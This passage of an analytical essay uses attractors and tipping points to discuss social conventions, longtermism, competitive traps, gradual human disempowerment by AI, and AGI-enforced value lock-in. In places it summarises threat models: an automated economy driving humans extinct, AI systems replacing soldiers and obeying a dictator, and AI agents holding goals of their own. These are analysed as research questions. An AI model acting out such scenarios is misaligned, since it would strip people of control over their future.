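The researchers then introduced confederates who always used a different name. In the five groups where confederates made up at most 21 per cent of members, the old name survived, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, at least 72 per cent of the others adopted the new name. Two of the groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

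The experiment by Centola and colleagues is good evidence that a social tipping point can exist, because they varied the size of the minority instead of picking out famous revolutions afterwards. But they say they do not expect the 25 per cent threshold to be universal. In their model, it depends on how many past interactions people remember, and it rises when people are attached to the old convention.

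States and firms differ from these participants in more basic ways. Any name for a face worked equally well for two players as long as both used it, but a company that slows down may lose customers or investors even if a quarter of its rivals do the same. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma with random meetings, no committed minority can make restraint the better choice for the others. The participants also had equal influence, whereas a quarter of the world's governments could not make the United States and China disarm. And if five companies lead an industry, one is 20 per cent of them and two are 40 per cent, so the outcome depends on which companies commit.

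### Interventions that backfire

Du Plessis and colleagues raise the possibility of policies that improve one measure of stability while shrinking the basin, so that the system looks more stable but is easier to tip. Suppose a system recovers from small shocks in one month and tips after any shock larger than 10. A reform cuts the recovery time to two weeks but lowers the limit to 5. Fluctuations become smaller and less alike from one moment to the next, so the usual indicators improve, but a shock of 7, which used to be harmless, now causes a collapse. A rule that makes funds sell immediately after any loss might have this effect. Each fund would return to its leverage limit quickly after a small fall in prices, but a large fall would make them all sell at once.

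A warning can cause the crisis it predicts. If a regulator published a false alarm about a bank like Diamond's, patient depositors could come to expect a run and withdraw their money, which would cause one, and the false alarm would then be recorded as a correct prediction.

When a system has more than two attractors, a push out of a bad state can end in a worse one. For example, a system might have valleys at 0, 2 and 4, separated by ridges at 1 and 3. If it starts at 0, a push of 2 moves it to the best state, at 2, but a push of 3.5 carries it over the second ridge and into the worst state, at 4. Disarmament could overshoot in this way if it left two nuclear rivals with too few missiles to deter a surprise attack, as in the earlier missile example.

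People usually don't know where the other basins lie, which is a reason to prefer measures they can reverse while they watch the result. Raising c to 0.4 takes more total effort than raising it to 1, but it leaves far more time to notice a problem and turn back.

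## Attractors in arguments about the long-term future

Some philosophers apply the idea of attractor states to the whole future of humanity. Most are longtermists, who hold that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that an action today can have a lasting effect if it changes which persistent state the world enters. This is a reply to the natural objection that the effects of anything we do today will fade.

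"The Case for Strong Longtermism" defines a persistent state as a set of conditions in which the world, once it enters, has an extremely long expected stay. This is broader than an attractor because nothing has to push the world back after a disturbance. Extinction qualifies because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. The paper's argument has three premises: the world could soon settle into one of at least two persistent states, these states differ greatly in value, and we can now change how likely each one is.

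### Whether effects fade

Suppose the world is always in either a good state or a bad one. Each century it has a chance a of falling from good to bad and a chance b of climbing back. An action today that raises the probability of the good state by d still makes a difference of d(1 − a − b)ᵗ after t centuries. Over all of time, this adds up to

extra centuries in the good state = d / (a + b)

Raising the probability by one percentage point is worth a tenth of a century if a and b are both 5 per cent, and 500 centuries if both are one in 100,000. Most effects fade because most features of society change easily in both directions.

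Extinction makes b zero, so the average gain from preventing it depends only on a. If humanity faces a 1 per cent risk of extinction in every later century, preventing extinction today gains 100 centuries on average. Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴, assumes 10,000 centuries with ten billion lives in each. The argument therefore works only if the risk becomes very low. Someone who thinks the world will always be as dangerous as it is now has less reason to think preventing extinction is enormously valuable, though it would still save everyone alive.

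The premise about value can also be disputed. On some ethical views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. Another difficulty is that other civilisations might replace ours. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as human civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it first appears. Both difficulties matter less when the choice is between a good and a bad future for a large population that will exist either way.

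To test the premise about present action, Greaves and MacAskill compare several ways of spending $100. Malaria bednets save about 0.025 lives per $100 in the near future. The table shows their estimates of the future lives saved, or the equivalent in value, for three possible sizes of the future.

| Use of $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
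| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the smallest estimate of the number of future lives, only spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets, and the figures for AI safety have the least evidence behind them. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. They acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such estimates.

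The result can hold even if these numbers are badly wrong, but not if there is much doubt about whether the spending helps at all. Safety research that makes AI easier to control might also lead companies to release more powerful systems sooner. If the spending were 51 per cent likely to reduce the risk and 49 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount, only 2 per cent of the benefit would remain, or 2 lives instead of 100. If the constant 1 per cent risk of extinction also cut the expected future to 10¹² lives, the figure would be 0.02, slightly below the figure for bednets.

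Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry, that a medieval longtermist might have tried to spread Christianity by force without considering the benefits of science. They reply that people can allow for possibilities they have not thought of, and that it is too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. Their reply seems right for some actions, such as tracking asteroids, but it is less clear that it holds for interventions in a competition, where rivals respond.

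Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that some available actions have very large expected effects on the far future. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive version.

### Competition as a long-run trap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that if nobody controls the competition between future beings, evolution may favour those that give up leisure, art and perhaps even consciousness in order to multiply faster. The share of the population that spends resources on anything besides competing would then settle near zero. Suppose half of all beings reinvest everything and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the other half keep some leisure and grow by 2.7 per cent. After 1,000 years, the second group makes up only about 5 per cent of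 the total. If somebody then created more beings of that type, their share would shrink again, so this state is an attractor in the strict sense as long as the competition continues.

Bostrom's proposed escape was a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. The number of independent powers then stays at one because the agency can stop rivals from forming.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described a broader trap in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander argues that people who compete for one thing sacrifice whatever else they value if doing so gives them an edge. For example, if one shop opens on Sundays, its rivals have to follow. In the end every shopkeeper has lost a day off and none has gained customers. The amount of the sacrificed good that survives, in this case free time, settles at a low level because a shopkeeper who closes alone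 on Sundays loses business. Unlike in Bostrom's case, nobody has to die out, because the same people change their behaviour. A law on opening hours would restore the day off, so the trap depends on nobody being able to make and enforce one.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch drew attention to processes that continue whichever agents carry them out. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter by a French AI safety centre, retells a story of this kind, the "production web". In it, companies that keep people in their decisions are slower than fully automated ones and lose out to them. The share of the economy that runs without human decisions settles at a stable level, and shutting down one automated company does not change it, because another takes over its customers. In the story, the automated economy then uses up resources that people need to live, a runaway process that ends in human extinction.

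In a well-known precursor to these arguments, Karl Marx claimed that competition between capitalists would hold wages down until the system broke. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that wages are now far higher than in Marx's time. They credit institutions that responded to the pressure, such as markets that created new kinds of work and elections that led to the welfare state. So competitive pressure can be real without determining where a society ends up. But in the industrial age employers needed workers, and governments needed soldiers and taxpayers. The next argument is about what happens if employers and governments no longer need people in these roles.

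### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors argue that people could lose control of the future without any AI system rebelling. Human influence over the economy, the state and culture would fall as AI takes over work in all three. In CeSIA's summary of the argument, a company that refuses to automate becomes uncompetitive and a state that refuses loses influence abroad, while each change makes the next harder to reverse. Losses in one area also spread, since economic power shapes politics and politics shapes culture. Human influence would then settle at a low level because people would have little left to bargain with. For example, Kulveit and his co-authors argue that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens.

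Goldstein and Salib reply that voters would demand a share of the wealth. Suppose AI businesses receive 95 per cent of all income, and a tax passes half of that to citizens. Citizens then have 52.5 per cent of all purchasing power, so the economy still has to produce what they want.

They also dispute the comparison with oil states that ignore their citizens. Such a state owns the oil and needs few people to sell it, whereas private owners of AI could stop production or refuse to pay taxes. Norway has great oil wealth and has remained responsive to its voters. Political scientists explain this kind of difference by how many supporters a leader needs. A dictator with 100 units to spend can give five generals 20 each. A leader who needs 51 voters can give them less than 2 each, so a public service worth 3 to everyone is a better way to win support, whether or not the voters have jobs.

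It depends on elections continuing to decide who governs. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to help a leader who cancels an election, but AI systems might replace them and obey. Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents may have goals of their own that conflict with the leader's. This conflict could restrain a dictator, but it would not necessarily help people.

Both sides could be right about different starting points. Citizens who can vote can secure an income, which helps them defend their right to vote, while citizens who have neither may be unable to regain them. If so, there are two attractors, and the outcome depends on which basin a country is in when AI replaces most labour. Nobody has shown where the boundary between the two basins lies.

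### Whether AI could make an outcome permanent

Rulers have often wanted to keep their societies unchanged, but they died, their successors had other ideas, and rivals attacked. *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of the work people do, could remove these obstacles. In the method MacAskill's essay describes, a dominant power writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI control of the police and the army, and stores copies of it in several places. As the working systems learn and change, the enforcers reload the original to check that their goal is still the same.

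Copying makes this far more reliable than any human institution. Suppose five copies each have a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and every year the majority overwrites any copy that differs. A corrupted version can become the majority only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same year, which happens about once in 100,000 years. With 21 copies, it happens about once in 30 million billion years. The overwriting is a balancing feedback, so the constitution would be an attractor as well as a case of lock-in. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but if the original contains a flaw that an attacker can exploit, every copy contains it too.

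MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", because a ruler who could change a society may never choose to. He also argues that a short hold on power can grow into a permanent one. A government that is secure for 10 years could use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. Whether this works depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. A government with a constant 10 per cent chance of losing power in each period will eventually fall, but if that chance starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the government has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

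Rivalry is the most serious obstacle. Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, thinks technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and internal disorder as sources of change, but is less likely to stop societies from attacking one another. He suggests it might do so if one power gained an overwhelming lead, if the main powers agreed to divide up space, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. One commenter, in a discussion of a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, put the chance that defence would have the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, though any such number is a guess about technology that does not exist.

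Goldstein and Salib object that the case for lock-in assumes an institution with unchallenged military and economic power, and that no such institution has ever existed. They see no clear way for one to emerge from a world of liberal democracies. MacAskill thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He adds that lock-in does not require a single ruler, since rival states could build AI systems that enforce a treaty between them. Goldstein and Salib doubt that states would want such a permanent deal when contracts and laws of limited duration are available.

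Another objection is that values drift even in things that do not die. The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, notes that cities, firms and nations can last indefinitely but often change their values, and that old software stops working properly. This shows that a long life alone is not enough to lock in values. The objection is weaker against a system built to detect and reverse changes, because no city or firm has ever been built that way.

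New discoveries might also upset a fixed order. MacAskill expects them to run out once society has invented nearly everything it can, but Goldstein and Salib cite work suggesting that new ideas may never run out. MacAskill also claims, more generally, that societies are malleable early and rigid later, a claim that *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious. History cannot settle the matter, because no past society had the technology in question.

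Goldstein and Salib also doubt that fixed values would do much harm, since markets can satisfy people whose morals never improve. They concede that this assumes welfare means getting what one wants. MacAskill's example of a dictator who could design his subjects makes that assumption hard to accept. The dictator would not need to watch or punish them, because he could make them want the regime they live under.

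### What crashes and arms races could do on this scale

An arms race could end civilisation if it led to a nuclear war or to an AI system that nobody could control, while a market crash is unlikely to do so directly. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. It distinguishes the hazard, such as a weapon or a virus, from the vulnerability of the society it strikes. Feedback within the society can make the harm much larger than the initial damage. For instance, a nuclear war could cool the climate and cause famine in countries that no missile had hit.

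Arms races matter in this account mainly because they create hazards. Each government has a reason to keep its nuclear weapons, even though everyone would be safer if no government had them. Arnscheidt and colleagues attribute this to a general property of complex systems, in which selection among the parts can favour behaviour that harms the whole.

Crashes matter more for their effect on the world's vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball in a valley, with catastrophic states in other valleys. A crash that empties public budgets could make the valley shallower, so that a pandemic the world would otherwise survive pushes it into a catastrophic state. Close links between countries can both reduce and increase vulnerability. Trade helps a country through a bad harvest, but it can also spread a larger failure everywhere.

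Arnscheidt and colleagues call this picture vastly oversimplified. They do not define a quantity that measures the state of the world, so nobody can calculate how high the ridge is or how far a given crash would lower it. The picture is a reasonable way to organise research, but not evidence that a second valley exists.

Past disasters suggest that civilisation usually recovers. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and the population returned to its earlier level within about two centuries. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity, and the world economy grew rapidly afterwards. Such setbacks, though terrible, are brief on a scale of millions of years. But modern societies may recover less easily. Most people now depend on fertiliser, machinery and crop varieties that few of them could replace, and people have forgotten many older methods. Arnscheidt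 and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the world could recover from a global collapse.

A recoverable crisis could have permanent effects if it changed who held power at a decisive moment. During the Great Depression, the Nazi party's share of the German vote rose from under 3 per cent in 1928 to 37 per cent in July 1932. Its rule ended in 1945 because other countries defeated it. If MacAskill is right about AGI, a similar government that came to power just before the technology arrived might never fall. An arms race could have a similar effect by determining which country was ahead when AGI arrived. This is probably the strongest link between crises that last years and outcomes that last for millennia, but it depends on lock-in being possible.

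### The power needed to end competition

Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risks, argues that humanity is heading for one of two attractors, catastrophe or oppression. Catastrophe becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to cause a disaster. If anyone could make a deadly virus and one person in ten million wanted to, that would be about 800 people. This growth is a runaway process, but the collapse it leads to is an attractor only if something prevents recovery. Oppression fits the definition of an attractor better, because a state that watches everyone to prevent disasters can use the same surveillance to stop people from limiting its power, so power becomes concentrated and stays that way.

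Schmachtenberger calls for a "third attractor", a society that prevents catastrophe without oppression. The name doesn't show that such a society would be stable. A society halfway between anarchy and tyranny might be on a ridge between two valleys, needing constant effort to stay there. It would be an attractor only if something restored the balance when power became too concentrated or too scattered. Goldstein and Salib's answer would be elections, courts and separate branches of government, which restrain rulers without doing away with them. These institutions work within countries, but the most dangerous competition is between countries.

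Bostrom's singleton would end that competition, as would the benevolent superintelligence that Alexander hoped for. Either would need enough power to defeat every rival, which would also make it very hard to remove if it turned out badly. MacAskill describes a milder version of the problem as the "lock-in paradox", in which society has to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to limit competition between values is the most likely cause of lock-in. He would rather accept the risks of competition, under which he expects values to converge much more slowly.

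The "long reflection" shows how much power even a cautious plan might need. Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity first make itself safe, then spend perhaps centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib point out that an economy growing by 3 per cent a year becomes about 360 times as large in 200 years. To keep such growth from transforming society before the debate ended, somebody would have to hold it back everywhere.

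They also give an example of why good intentions do not justify taking such power. Suppose a well-meaning group that ended democracy would have a 20 per cent chance of achieving half of the best possible future, and would otherwise achieve nothing. The expected result is 10 per cent of the best. Democracy would be far better if it were certain to achieve 45 per cent, even though that is less than the half the group was aiming for. The numbers are invented, and someone who thinks that continued competition will probably end in extinction would put the figure for democracy much lower than 45 per cent.

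An international body with narrower powers might avoid the worst of the dilemma. It could inspect laboratories and data centres but have no army, and its mandate could lapse unless members renewed it. But the limits that make such a body easy to remove also make it easy for states to escape. The Washington Naval Treaty, for example, posed no risk of oppression, but Japan could leave it by giving two years' notice.
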